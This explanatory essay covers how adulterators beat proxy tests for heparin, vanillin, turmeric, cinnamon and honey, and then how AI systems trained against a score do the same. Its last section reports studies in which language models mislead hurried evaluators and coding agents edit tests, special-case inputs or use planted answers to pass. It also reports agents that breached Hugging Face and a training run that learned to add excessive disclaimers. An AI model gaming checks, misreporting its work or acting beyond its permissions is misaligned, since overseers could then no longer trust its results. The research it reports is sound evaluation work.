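| Unlikely, or impossible to assess | 3 | 7 | 75 |

The FDA could not link any death to contaminated heparin, but its evidence was too poor to rule out a link. Only 13 reports included a lot number, and many of the patients were so ill that their disease could have killed them.

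Monthly figures suggest some additional deaths. The FDA's database contains an average of 11 heparin-related death reports a month for January to October 2007 and 39 a month for the next five months, about 140 more in total than the earlier rate would predict. But these counts include duplicates, and publicity probably led doctors to report deaths they would otherwise have attributed to illness. The excess is therefore a poor estimate of how many people OSCS killed.

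### Who added the OSCS

FDA investigators believe that Chinese producers of crude heparin added OSCS to cut costs. Thousands of small workshops processed the pig intestines, and traders combined their output before selling it to manufacturers, a system much like the milk collecting stations that supplied Sanlu. The FDA had not inspected any Chinese heparin company in the 20 months before the crisis. Chinese officials denied that the contamination had happened in China and refused to let the FDA conduct a criminal investigation there. By 2012 nobody had identified or punished those responsible, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012).

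Intent is therefore an inference, though a strong one. OSCS does not occur in nature, so someone probably made it. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* reports that OSCS entered the heparin during the first steps of production and concludes that someone added it intentionally. Chemical analysis can support the claim about when it entered much better than the claim about intent.

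Someone probably chose OSCS to pass the clotting test, but this is inferred, since no document or confession shows what the producers knew. An inert filler would have lowered the reading, and GAO cites researchers who argued that whoever chose OSCS knew it would delay clotting.

### What replaced the clotting test

The US Pharmacopeia revised its heparin standard in three stages. In 2008 it added NMR and electrophoresis to check that a sample was heparin and contained no OSCS. The next year it replaced electrophoresis with a form of chromatography that separates molecules by charge, and replaced the clotting test with a more specific test of activity. In 2014 it added limits on chain length and tightened the limits on impurities.

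Heparin works by helping antithrombin, a blood protein, block two clotting enzymes. The new activity test uses purified ingredients and measures the effect on each enzyme separately, which avoids interference from OSCS. The ratio of the two results must be between 0.9 and 1.1, so a substitute that delays clotting in some other way will probably fail.

Besides looking for OSCS, the operator of the NMR test checks for five groups of peaks that belong to heparin and makes sure that certain other parts of the spectrum are empty. A contaminant that no chemist has seen before might produce a peak in those parts.

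Specialists disagree about how much protection these changes give. Devlin and colleagues warn that the new methods mainly target OSCS and may leave heparin poorly protected against other contaminants. Szajek and colleagues, who include scientists from the FDA, the US Pharmacopeia and heparin manufacturers, do not think another contaminant could pass. Several of them helped to write the standard, so they have an interest in defending it, but the details partly support them. A substitute now has to resemble heparin in structure, charge, chain length and two kinds of activity. They concede, however, that relying on a potency test is riskier than using the specific chemical tests available for simpler drugs.

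### Vanillin and the average of eight carbon atoms

Vanillin, the main flavour compound in vanilla beans, is far cheaper to make from other materials, and the substitute can be the same molecule as the natural one. *The Application of NMR Spectroscopy and Chemometrics in Authentication of Spices* reports that a kilogram of natural vanillin takes about 50 kilograms of pods. Less than 1% of the world's vanillin comes from natural sources, while about 85% comes from guaiacol, a chemical made from petroleum.

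The bean origin of vanillin, for which some buyers pay extra, is a credence attribute. In vanilla extract, other compounds from the bean can help confirm that origin. Purified vanillin has lost them, as *From Waste to Value* points out, so laboratories measure isotopes. The vanilla orchid, like agave and pineapple, uses crassulacean acid metabolism, a different kind of photosynthesis from that of C3 and C4 plants. Its vanillin usually has a different δ13C from vanillin made from petroleum.

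The standard measurement gives one δ13C value for the whole sample, which is a precise proxy for origin. But this value averages the eight carbon atoms in each vanillin molecule, so it does not show how carbon-13 is distributed among them. According to *Site-specific hydrogen isotope measurements of vanillin by 2H-qNMR and GC-IRMS*, for example, alcohol from maize and alcohol from agave have similar overall carbon isotope ratios, but the ratios at each of the two carbon atoms differ significantly.

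A cheat could use the same weakness to disguise synthetic vanillin by raising its carbon-13 content until the average matched that of bean vanillin. Suppose the average is −20 for bean vanillin and −30 for synthetic (both figures are invented). To raise the average by 10 by changing only one of the eight carbon positions, the value there must rise by 8 × 10 = 80, for example from −30 to +50.

The overall value would then look right, but a measurement at that position would not. One of vanillin's carbon atoms is in a side group called the methoxy group. *Comparison of Carbon Isotope Ratio Measurement of the Vanillin Methoxy Group* gives a range of −7 to −26 for this atom in bean vanillin, so a value of +50 would be abnormal. The seller could spread the change over several positions, but would then have to get each one right.

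An isotope pattern like that would be strong evidence of intent, because it would be unlikely to arise by accident. It is unclear how often sellers have altered vanillin this way. The review of spice authentication lists two kinds of fraud, substituting synthetic vanillin for natural and labelling synthetic vanillin as natural, and a seller can attempt either without altering the isotopes. Isotope tampering is therefore better treated as a known weakness of the overall measurement than as a fraud with an identified culprit.

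NMR can measure isotopes at separate positions because atoms in different parts of the molecule produce different peaks. Le, Martineau and colleagues (2022), in *Site-specific carbon isotope measurements of vanillin reference materials*, used NMR to measure standard samples that other laboratories can use to check their results. Measuring one position may not be enough to identify the source. The methoxy carbon in vanillin made from wood ranges from about −19 to −28, so a reading of −22 would fit both wood and beans. Analysts can narrow the possibilities by measuring other carbon positions and the hydrogen isotopes.

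These measurements supplement the overall ratio. *Application of 13C Quantitative NMR Spectroscopy to Isotopic Analyses for Vanillin Authentication* still describes measuring the overall ratio as the official method for carbon isotope analysis, but warns that small amounts of impurities can distort the result.

### Colour as a sign of quality

Buyers often use colour as a proxy for the quality and purity of turmeric. Lead chromate, a yellow pigment, makes dull turmeric look brighter. Calling a buyer's glance a test stretches the term, and if it counts, the chalk that sellers once put in thin milk would be an engineered adulterant too. But the deception has the same structure, since the buyer relies on something that usually accompanies quality and the seller supplies it without the quality.

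In Bangladesh, Forsyth and colleagues linked raised blood lead levels to turmeric treated with the pigment lead chromate. *A scoping review of turmeric adulteration based on data from six continents* reports that the country's food safety authority responded by announcing that adulterating turmeric was a crime, warning consumers, traders and workers in root-polishing mills, and fining traders it found treating roots with the pigment. The discovery of these traders is the clearest documented evidence of deliberate adulteration in the three cases.

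The authority also trained its staff to use handheld X-ray fluorescence analysers. These direct X-rays at a sample, and each element in it gives off X-rays of characteristic energies, so the analyser detects lead however good the colour looks. But the test targets only certain elements, and sellers can use other yellow dyes that contain no lead. Indian studies covered by the review found one such dye, metanil yellow, in 150 of 947 commercial samples.

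Lead chromate remains common across the border in eastern India. *Systemic drivers of toxic food adulteration* found evidence of it in all 15 cities studied in the state of Bihar. More than half of the samples exceeded the legal limit of 10 micrograms of lead per gram. Polished roots and loose powder were more likely than other forms of turmeric to contain high levels of lead.

The worst samples contained 5,000 to 6,000 micrograms of lead per gram. Lead makes up about 64% of lead chromate by weight, so even these samples were less than 1% lead chromate. That is too little to profit from the added weight, so the obvious reason for adding it is colour. Soil is an unlikely source of the lead, according to *Africa, an Emerging Exporter of Turmeric*, because the roots take up little lead from it.

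### Lead in American applesauce

In October 2023, routine blood tests in North Carolina identified four young children with lead poisoning. All four had eaten the same brand of cinnamon applesauce. Pouches from their homes contained lead at 200 to 300 times the level at which the FDA recommends action, and the distributor eventually recalled nearly three million pouches.

In *Investigation of Lead and Chromium Exposure After Consumption of Contaminated Cinnamon-Containing Applesauce*, Troeschel, Buser and colleagues (2025) collected 566 cases from 44 states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico. More than half were in children under two. Only about a fifth of cases had reported possible symptoms, so most would probably have gone unnoticed without blood testing.

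The count could be too low or too high. Many affected children never had a blood test, and some states looked for cases more thoroughly than others. But about 2.5% of young American children have enough lead in their blood to meet the CDC's threshold anyway, and some of those who ate the applesauce may have been exposed elsewhere. Officials classed 130 cases as confirmed, which they did only if a check of the child's surroundings found no other significant source of lead.

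The FDA traced the lead to cinnamon ground in Ecuador. It later found chromium as well and determined that both metals came from lead chromate. Troeschel and colleagues consider this a sign of economic adulteration because sellers have used the pigment to improve the colour and weight of other spices, including turmeric and paprika. Nobody had established where the lead chromate came from, so they inferred the motive from those other cases. If someone did add it for colour, they were probably deceiving a cinnamon buyer in the supply chain, since parents never saw the spice by itself.

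### Whether a closer test is safer

These cases show that the pattern is not limited to one kind of test. They also differ in how closely a substitute must resemble the real product to pass.

| Product | Proxy test | What a substitute needs in order to pass | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heparin | Delay in clotting | An effect on clotting | Strong inference, nobody identified |
| Vanillin | Overall carbon isotope ratio | The right average | Uncertain for isotope tampering |
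| Turmeric | Colour | A yellow pigment | Documented in Bangladesh |
| Cinnamon in applesauce | Probably colour | A suitable pigment | Inferred from the pigment |

Of these tests, the clotting test for heparin came closest to measuring the quality it was meant to check. This made cheating harder, because a dye or an inert powder such as starch would have failed. Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS) does have some of heparin's anticoagulant effect, whereas melamine adds no protein to milk.

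That closeness did not protect patients, because the clotting test did not measure safety. It may even have made the fraud more dangerous, because only a substance that acts on the blood could pass, and OSCS harmed patients through another of its effects on the blood. An inert filler would also have been dangerous, because it would have weakened the heparin, but the old test would probably have detected it.

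## What decides whether testers or adulterators gain ground

For a dishonest seller, adulteration is a business decision. In 2021, according to EU figures, imported honey cost €2.32 a kilogram and rice syrup about €0.50. A half-and-half blend would therefore have cost about €1.41, and a seller who passed it off as honey would have made about €0.91 a kilogram more than one who resold pure honey.

### When fraud stops paying

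If a seller who is caught loses only the consignment, fraud is profitable until the chance of detection exceeds 0.91/2.32, or about 39%. The European Commission's *Questions and answers surrounding Honey adulteration* (2023) gives a slightly lower honey price for the same year, €2.17, but using it changes the result by less than one percentage point.

A seller may also have to pay to disguise the syrup, and an authority may fine him. With every amount per kilogram of blend:

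break-even chance of detection = (saving − cost of disguise) / (value of honey + fine)

The disguise costs and fines in the table are invented.

| Blend and costs | Net saving | Loss if detected | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half syrup, no disguise or fine | €0.91 | €2.32 | 39% |
| Half syrup, disguise costs €0.20 | €0.71 | €2.32 | 31% |
| Half syrup, fine equal to the honey's value | €0.91 | €4.64 | 20% |
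| Half syrup, both of these | €0.71 | €4.64 | 15% |
| Half syrup, fine of five times the value | €0.91 | €13.92 | 7% |
| One-tenth syrup, no disguise or fine | €0.18 | €2.32 | 8% |

The last row shows that a small chance of detection is enough to deter a seller who adds only a little syrup, but small amounts are also the hardest to detect.

Disguising the syrup seems to add little to its cost. Ždiniaková and colleagues price rice syrup at €0.40 to €0.60 a kilogram, depending on its purity. Going from the lowest price to the highest adds only €0.10 to a kilogram of half-and-half blend and lowers the break-even chance from 41% to 37%. In 2020, CSE found syrups offered as test-passing for roughly €0.60 to €0.80 a kilogram at the exchange rate of the time. Even at €0.80, the break-even chance is 33%.

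The real chance of detection was well below these figures. According to the European Commission, officials sampled 15% of the honey consignments that arrived for import checks during the 2021–22 survey. Even if the test were perfect, a seller would have had an 85% chance of getting through. At that rate, half-and-half blends would be unprofitable only if every detected seller lost the consignment and paid a fine of about 1.6 times its value.

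Authorities had investigated 44 operators and sanctioned seven when the Commission published its account. If only that share of detected sellers paid a fine, the fine would have to be about ten times the value of the honey. The comparison is rough, since some of the 44 may have done nothing wrong and more sanctions may have followed. But the model may also overstate enforcement, because it assumes that detected sellers lose their honey, and the Commission concluded that some of the suspicious honey was still on the market.

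The EU now also flags exporters whose honey fails an official inspection. Inspectors then check every shipment from the exporter until ten have been satisfactory, according to the *Joint Statement on Honey Adulteration* by Apimondia, BeeLife, EPBA and COPA-COGECA, four organisations that represent beekeepers and farmers. Suppose an exporter sends ten clean shipments whenever he is flagged and adulterates all the rest, with a 15% chance of detection each time. About 40% of his shipments would then contain syrup. That is a large reduction from 100%, but each adulterated shipment would be as profitable as before unless the flag also lost him honest business.

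Heavier penalties also cost honest sellers money, because genuine honey sometimes fails the test. Suppose an authority sets its sampling rate and fines just high enough to cancel the €0.91 gain, and punishes every failure alike. An honest seller's average loss per kilogram is then €0.91 times the false alarm rate, divided by the share of adulterated honey that the test catches. If the test catches 60% of adulterated honey, the seller loses about €0.08 when 5% of genuine honey fails, and €0.30, or 13% of the price, when 20% fails.

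In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, a mathematical study of audits, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) find that once audits are frequent enough to deter cheating, more of them only add false accusations. They also find that an inspecting firm that bears none of the harm from false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while society does better with frequent checks and milder penalties.

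### Why ten tests can be little better than one

When an agent fakes several things at once, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti multiply his chances of escaping each check to get his chance of escaping them all. By the same reasoning, three honey tests that each catch half of adulterated honey would together miss only an eighth of it.

The multiplication is valid only if adulterated honeys that pass one test are as likely as the rest to fail the next. Suppose 50 of 100 adulterated honeys contain ordinary syrup and 50 contain syrup purified to pass all three tests. Each test still catches half of the honeys, but all three catch the same half, so together they catch only 50%.

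Makers try to beat several tests at once, as with the "all pass" syrup that CSE found in India. EU investigators found that operators had used accredited laboratories to adjust blends of honey and syrup so that customers and officials would not detect them, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Investigation finds nearly half of honey imported to EU is adulterated*. A seller who does this learns before shipping whether a blend passes all the tests.

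Adding a test can still help by making adulteration more expensive to disguise. In the model, a half-and-half blend with no risk of detection is profitable until the syrup costs as much as honey, €2.32. With a 15% chance of losing the consignment, that limit falls to about €1.62, still more than three times syrup's 2021 price. A new test can therefore end the fraud through cost alone only if it is very expensive to beat.

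A laboratory pays for each sample it tests, but a syrup maker can develop a process once and spread the cost over everything they sell. If developing the process cost €100,000 (an invented figure) and they sold 10,000 tonnes, it would add one cent to the cost of each kilogram.

### Publishing a test or keeping it secret

When chemists publish a new marker, fraudsters soon find ways to remove it from their syrup, according to the joint statement. The four organisations suggest that laboratories disclose a marker's chemical identity only in audits or to courts. They also want a honey database that is closed to the public but available to all laboratories for evaluating their results.

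Keeping the details of a test secret makes it harder for an adulterator to design a product that passes, but also harder for an honest seller to dispute the result. If he doesn't know which compound the laboratory found, he can't show that it occurs naturally in his kind of honey. Independent chemists, who are the most likely to find such an exception, can't check either. Confidential disclosure to a court protects a seller whose case gets there, but a supermarket can drop him because of a test result long before any trial.

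Adulterators can also work out how to pass a secret test. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a mathematical study of how people respond to rules that sort them, calls secrecy "not a robust solution" because outsiders can often learn a rule from its results. A honey seller can send trial blends to a laboratory and use the results to look for one that passes, without knowing what the marker is.

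A workable compromise is to use different evidence for suspicion and for punishment. The European Commission used its unvalidated tests to identify suspects, and investigators then searched for other proof. Authorities could use a confidential marker in the same way. To punish someone on laboratory evidence alone, an authority would still need a method that other laboratories had tried and the accused could challenge.

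Some tests work nearly as well after they are published. A supplier who has watered his milk still has to add some kind of protein to pass a test for true protein, even if he knows what the laboratory measures. Publication weakens a test most when sellers can pass it by removing a trace of some substance.

### Random tests, stored samples and records

A laboratory can publish its full list of tests but keep secret which ones it will use on a given consignment. Suppose it has ten tests and can afford two per sample. If it always uses the same two, a seller only needs a syrup that passes those. If it picks two at random for each sample, it has a 38% chance of detecting a syrup that fails two of the ten. Running all ten would catch that syrup every time, so random choice mainly helps laboratories that can't afford every test, and it can't catch a syrup that passes all ten.

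Storing samples addresses that problem, because a seller cannot have a laboratory check trial blends with a test that nobody has invented yet. An authority would seal part of each sample it takes and retest it when better methods appear. This would not require a change in the law, since adding syrup to honey was already illegal when the honey was sold, even if tests could not detect it then.

Heparin is a partial precedent, since stored samples showed that the contamination had begun long before the outbreak. However, retesting comes too late to seize the goods, so the penalty has to be fines or lost business. If an authority kept samples from 15% of consignments and eventually detected half of the adulterated samples, it would need to impose a fine of about five times the honey's value to cancel the gain from a half-and-half blend. The company might also have closed by then. Honey changes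 in storage too, although its carbon isotope ratios should not.

Trade records can expose a packer who sells more honey than he bought, however pure the syrup he adds. The European Commission found that official laboratory methods, used alone, were weak against sophisticated fraud. It credited searches of documents, computers and phones with uncovering fraudsters. These searches revealed complicity between exporters and importers, according to eucrim's *From the Hives*. In such cases the exporter's certificate gives no protection, because the importer already knows about the syrup.

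A record is also a proxy, and a seller can fake it. The factory owner in Jaspur offered to bill syrup as honey, which would make a packer's purchases and sales agree. To detect this, an auditor has to trace the honey back to beekeepers and check whether their hives could have produced that much. Argentina makes this easier with an online system that all beekeepers producing honey for export must use. The system registers every step and is linked to the tax administration, so an invented purchase would presumably create income that some beekeeper had to explain.

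The joint statement describes the Argentine system but gives no figures for how much fraud the system prevents. It also reports that most audits already compare quantities bought and sold but do not look for fraud, and that auditors often know little about how people adulterate honey.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, with examples that include wind speeds and school tests. The table applies the paper's definitions to food.

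| Variant | How the measure and the goal come apart | Food example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest readings also picks out the largest errors | A dairy buys only the genuine milk with the highest crude protein, and some of it merely contains more urea |
| Extremal | The search for high readings leads to cases where the usual relation fails | A buyer looking for the most nitrogen turns to insects, whose protein the usual factor overstates |
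| Causal | The person using the measure changes something that raises it without serving the goal | A dairy has farmers give cows more nitrogen in their feed, which raises the urea in the milk |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims breaks the relation | A supplier adds melamine to watered milk |

Nobody cheats in the first three examples. Engineered adulterants belong to the adversarial variant, and melamine fits one form of it, the "cobra effect", especially well. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. As Manheim and Garrabrant define it, a regulator rewards a measure, and the person seeking the reward finds another cause of that measure, one that had been constant or unobserved. In milk, that cause is non-protein nitrogen, which was a steady 6% of total nitrogen until suppliers had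 a reason to change it.

Adulterators can also exploit natural variation. A seller could choose honey with a naturally low δ13C, which would let him add more maize syrup and still pass the first isotope test. He would be using the regressional weakness for an adversarial purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant note that these variants of Goodhart's law often occur together.

The damage done by favoring high test readings depends on how far the measure can depart from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pursuing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on how common very large gaps between measure and goal are. In genuine milk the gap is small, so a dairy that prefers high readings gains a little or wastes its effort. Once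 some suppliers use melamine, the highest readings may come from the most heavily adulterated milk, and the dairy would then choose the worst batches.

### What two theories predict

In the model by Hardt and colleagues, a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting people, and a "Contestant" then alters himself to satisfy it only if the change costs less than acceptance is worth to him. Their example is a school that admits children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents could satisfy this rule by filling an attic with cheap books that nobody reads.

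The model predicts that a test will keep working if it relies on features that are expensive to fake, ideally ones a cheat cannot change without giving up his profit. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer can easily reword a message but defeats his own purpose if he removes the harmful link. Their method was more accurate than a standard one even when there was little gaming. In watered milk, the equivalent feature is the protein content, because replacing the missing protein would cancel the profit from adding water.

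Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add that a feature that is easy to fake can still be useful if somebody checks it. In one of their examples, a loan applicant can qualify honestly at a cost of 0.6 or exaggerate his assets at a cost of 0.2. A 5% chance of detection raises the cost of lying to 0.3, so he still lies. A 40% chance raises it to 1.0, so he qualifies honestly. The lender therefore learns something from asking about assets only at the higher detection rate. Likewise, a dairy can keep relying on nitrogen measurements if it also checks for added nitrogen often enough.

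Economists reached the problem by asking how an employer should pay for work he can only partly measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) show that paying for one task draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, and in 1989 one teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the test answers. The reward for the measured task should be weaker when the neglected tasks are harder to measure, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

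For milk, the theory implies that a dairy that cannot check for additives should not pay much more for each extra gram of measured protein. A flat price would reduce the temptation to adulterate, but would not remove it if the dairy still rejected milk with low readings. It would also give farmers less reason to produce richer milk. The theory's other remedy is to restrict what people can do when their work is hard to measure. A dairy could supervise milking or run its own collecting stations. Sanlu did neither, and its formula was the worst contaminated, which fits the theory but is only one case.

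### How well "arms race" describes the record

Honey comes closest to an endless arms race, because sellers have changed their syrups as laboratories have changed their tests. The old tests still have some value, because sellers could use maize syrup again if laboratories dropped the protein comparison.

Recent surveys of milk, by contrast, have found only traces of melamine, and a supplier gains nothing by adding it within the legal limits. Suppliers could switch to another nitrogen compound, but the evidence that they have done so on a large scale is weak.

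Whether testers or adulterators gain ground depends largely on how much a cheat can still earn while passing the test. For honey, the protein comparison allows up to 7% apparent C4 sugar. Adding that much maize syrup would save about €0.13 a kilogram if it cost the same as rice syrup. A purified rice syrup can save several times more.

A fake heparin that passes the tests may now cost more to make than the real drug. It has to resemble heparin much more closely than OSCS did, which is likely to make it more expensive. Nobody has published a price for such a substitute, and specialists still disagree about whether one could pass. However, the pig intestines used to make heparin may become scarcer, which would raise the price of the real drug and make an expensive imitation worth attempting.

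## AI systems trained against a score

An adulterator searches for a substance that passes the test. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, automate a similar search when they train a model to score higher. They want good answers, but an answer can score well without being good.

### Where the score comes from

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then improve its answers with reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a question, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely.

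Sometimes people score the answers, either by rating them or by picking the better of two. Having people score every answer is too slow and expensive, so developers usually collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Its predictions then serve as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A computer can check a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with the known solution, and a program by running it through unit tests, each of which supplies an input and checks the output. Open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no such check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers have begun to use rubrics for these questions. A rubric lists criteria for each question, and another language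 model marks each criterion as met or not met.

All of these are proxy tests, and a bad answer can pass any of them:

| Scorer | What earns a high score | How a bad answer can earn one |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Looking right in the time available | Its error is hard to spot |
| A reward model | Resembling answers that people preferred | It is long and confident but wrong |
| Unit tests | Correct output for the tested inputs | It fails on other inputs |
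| A rubric and a grading model | Including what the rubric lists | It also makes false claims that no criterion covers |

RLHF uses one proxy to predict another. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and whether the reward model predicts that approval. The reward model learns people's mistakes and adds its own.

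Reward hacking means earning a high training or test score without delivering the quality the score stands for. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a narrower definition from a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, which requires the true objective to get worse as the proxy score improves. This would exclude cases where quality merely stays flat. According to *SpecBench* (2026), Skalse and colleagues also proved that almost every proxy can be hacked. That proof covers only what is possible, so experiments are needed to measure how often hacking happens.

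Early cases were easy to spot. Wen and colleagues mention a program that learned to play a boat game by circling and repeatedly hitting the same target, and a summarising model whose barely readable text scored highly on an automatic measure.

### Pushing a reward model too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can raise a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

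They then raised the proxy score in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, leaves the language model unchanged but has it write *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods the gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

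reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β × log *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the answers have moved from those the model gave at the start. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly that gain wears off. Gao and colleagues fitted both to their data, and the values depend on the method and the reward model. The gold score starts at zero by definition.

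In best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks when *d* equals α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, the peak comes when log *d* equals α/β − 1, and the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. (The second formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

For best-of-*n*, the number of answers determines *d*, since the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table uses invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

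| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

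Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

Simple random error can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score, though by less than expected. The proxies must therefore have had more damaging errors, which showed up under strong selection.

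Later work supports the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proposed a formula that accounts for the amount of preference data the proxy learned from, which fits their results closely. But all three studies used a model in place of human judgement.

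### Wrong answers that people believe

Wen and colleagues tested the effect on people. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on human judgements of that task, and the other on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest unit tests available.

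They then paid 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer was written before or after RLHF. Correctness hardly changed, but approval rose in every case.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
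|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the rate of false passes only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators judging the trained model did worse than chance.

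The people judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they weren't being careless. But its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Training had not used those tests, so the model's learned ability to pass simple tests carried over to new ones. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence than the original model and contradicted itself less.

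Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for matching the known answers. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The misleading answers were therefore likely caused by the flawed reward, not by reinforcement learning itself.

The results apply most clearly to hurried evaluators, and someone with an afternoon to check one answer might not be fooled. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which few people can read in three minutes. The two-test reward for programming was also very weak, though it agreed with the evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other.

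### Programs that pass impossible tests

Automatic checks avoid errors caused by fatigue or haste, but they can still measure the wrong thing. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made programming tasks that a correct program is certain to fail. They took short problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software from SWE-bench, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, a function has to count certain whole numbers. The right count for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3.

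They gave these tasks to agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. The instructions said to follow the specification, so any pass meant the agent had violated it. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also checked that the original human repair failed the altered tests, and removed the tasks where it passed.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks whose tests had been altered to expect one wrong value, but only 2.9% of short problems altered the same way. When the altered SWE-bench tests contradicted each other as well as the specification, it passed 54% of them. Agents edited the tests despite instructions not to, or wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

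Changing the instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests. The loosest instructions asked for a program that followed the specification and passed all the tests, which was impossible. But GPT-5's rate was still above 85% when the instructions mentioned only the specification and forbade changing the tests. The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain any flaw it found. The 76% and 54% on SWE-bench tasks came from instructions based on that version.

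On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, giving models an explicit way to hand the task back to a person lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but agents then did worse on ordinary tasks because they had less information.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that impossible tests can lead an agent to repair what looks like a broken assignment and openly say that it has done so. Their own tasks look solvable and imply that the agent should do the work itself. The researchers leave a clue to material such as a finished proof or a colleague's submission. They count it as cheating if the agent tries to use that material, but not if it only finds the clue.

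The table shows six of the nine agents they tested. The overall figure averages ten kinds of task.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Software repair | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 15% | 78% |

These rates depend heavily on the kind of task, so an agent's record on one kind does little to predict its record on another. Explicit reminders to work independently could greatly reduce cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

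*BAITBENCH* (2026) took a similar approach with machine-learning tasks that contained an optional shortcut. Two language-model judges classed 57% of runs as reward hacking. Rates for individual agents ranged from 21% to 76%.

Such benchmarks show how often finished agents take shortcuts, but not whether training taught them to. *SpecBench* cites Thaman (2026), which found that the rate of exploits rose from 0.6% to 13.9% after reinforcement learning. This is evidence that training is a cause.

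Developers have also run into this problem in their own training. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned, among other things, to raise an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. They also mention that OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face while being evaluated with reduced safeguards. OpenAI listed reward gaming as a contributing factor.

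### Graders that follow a rubric

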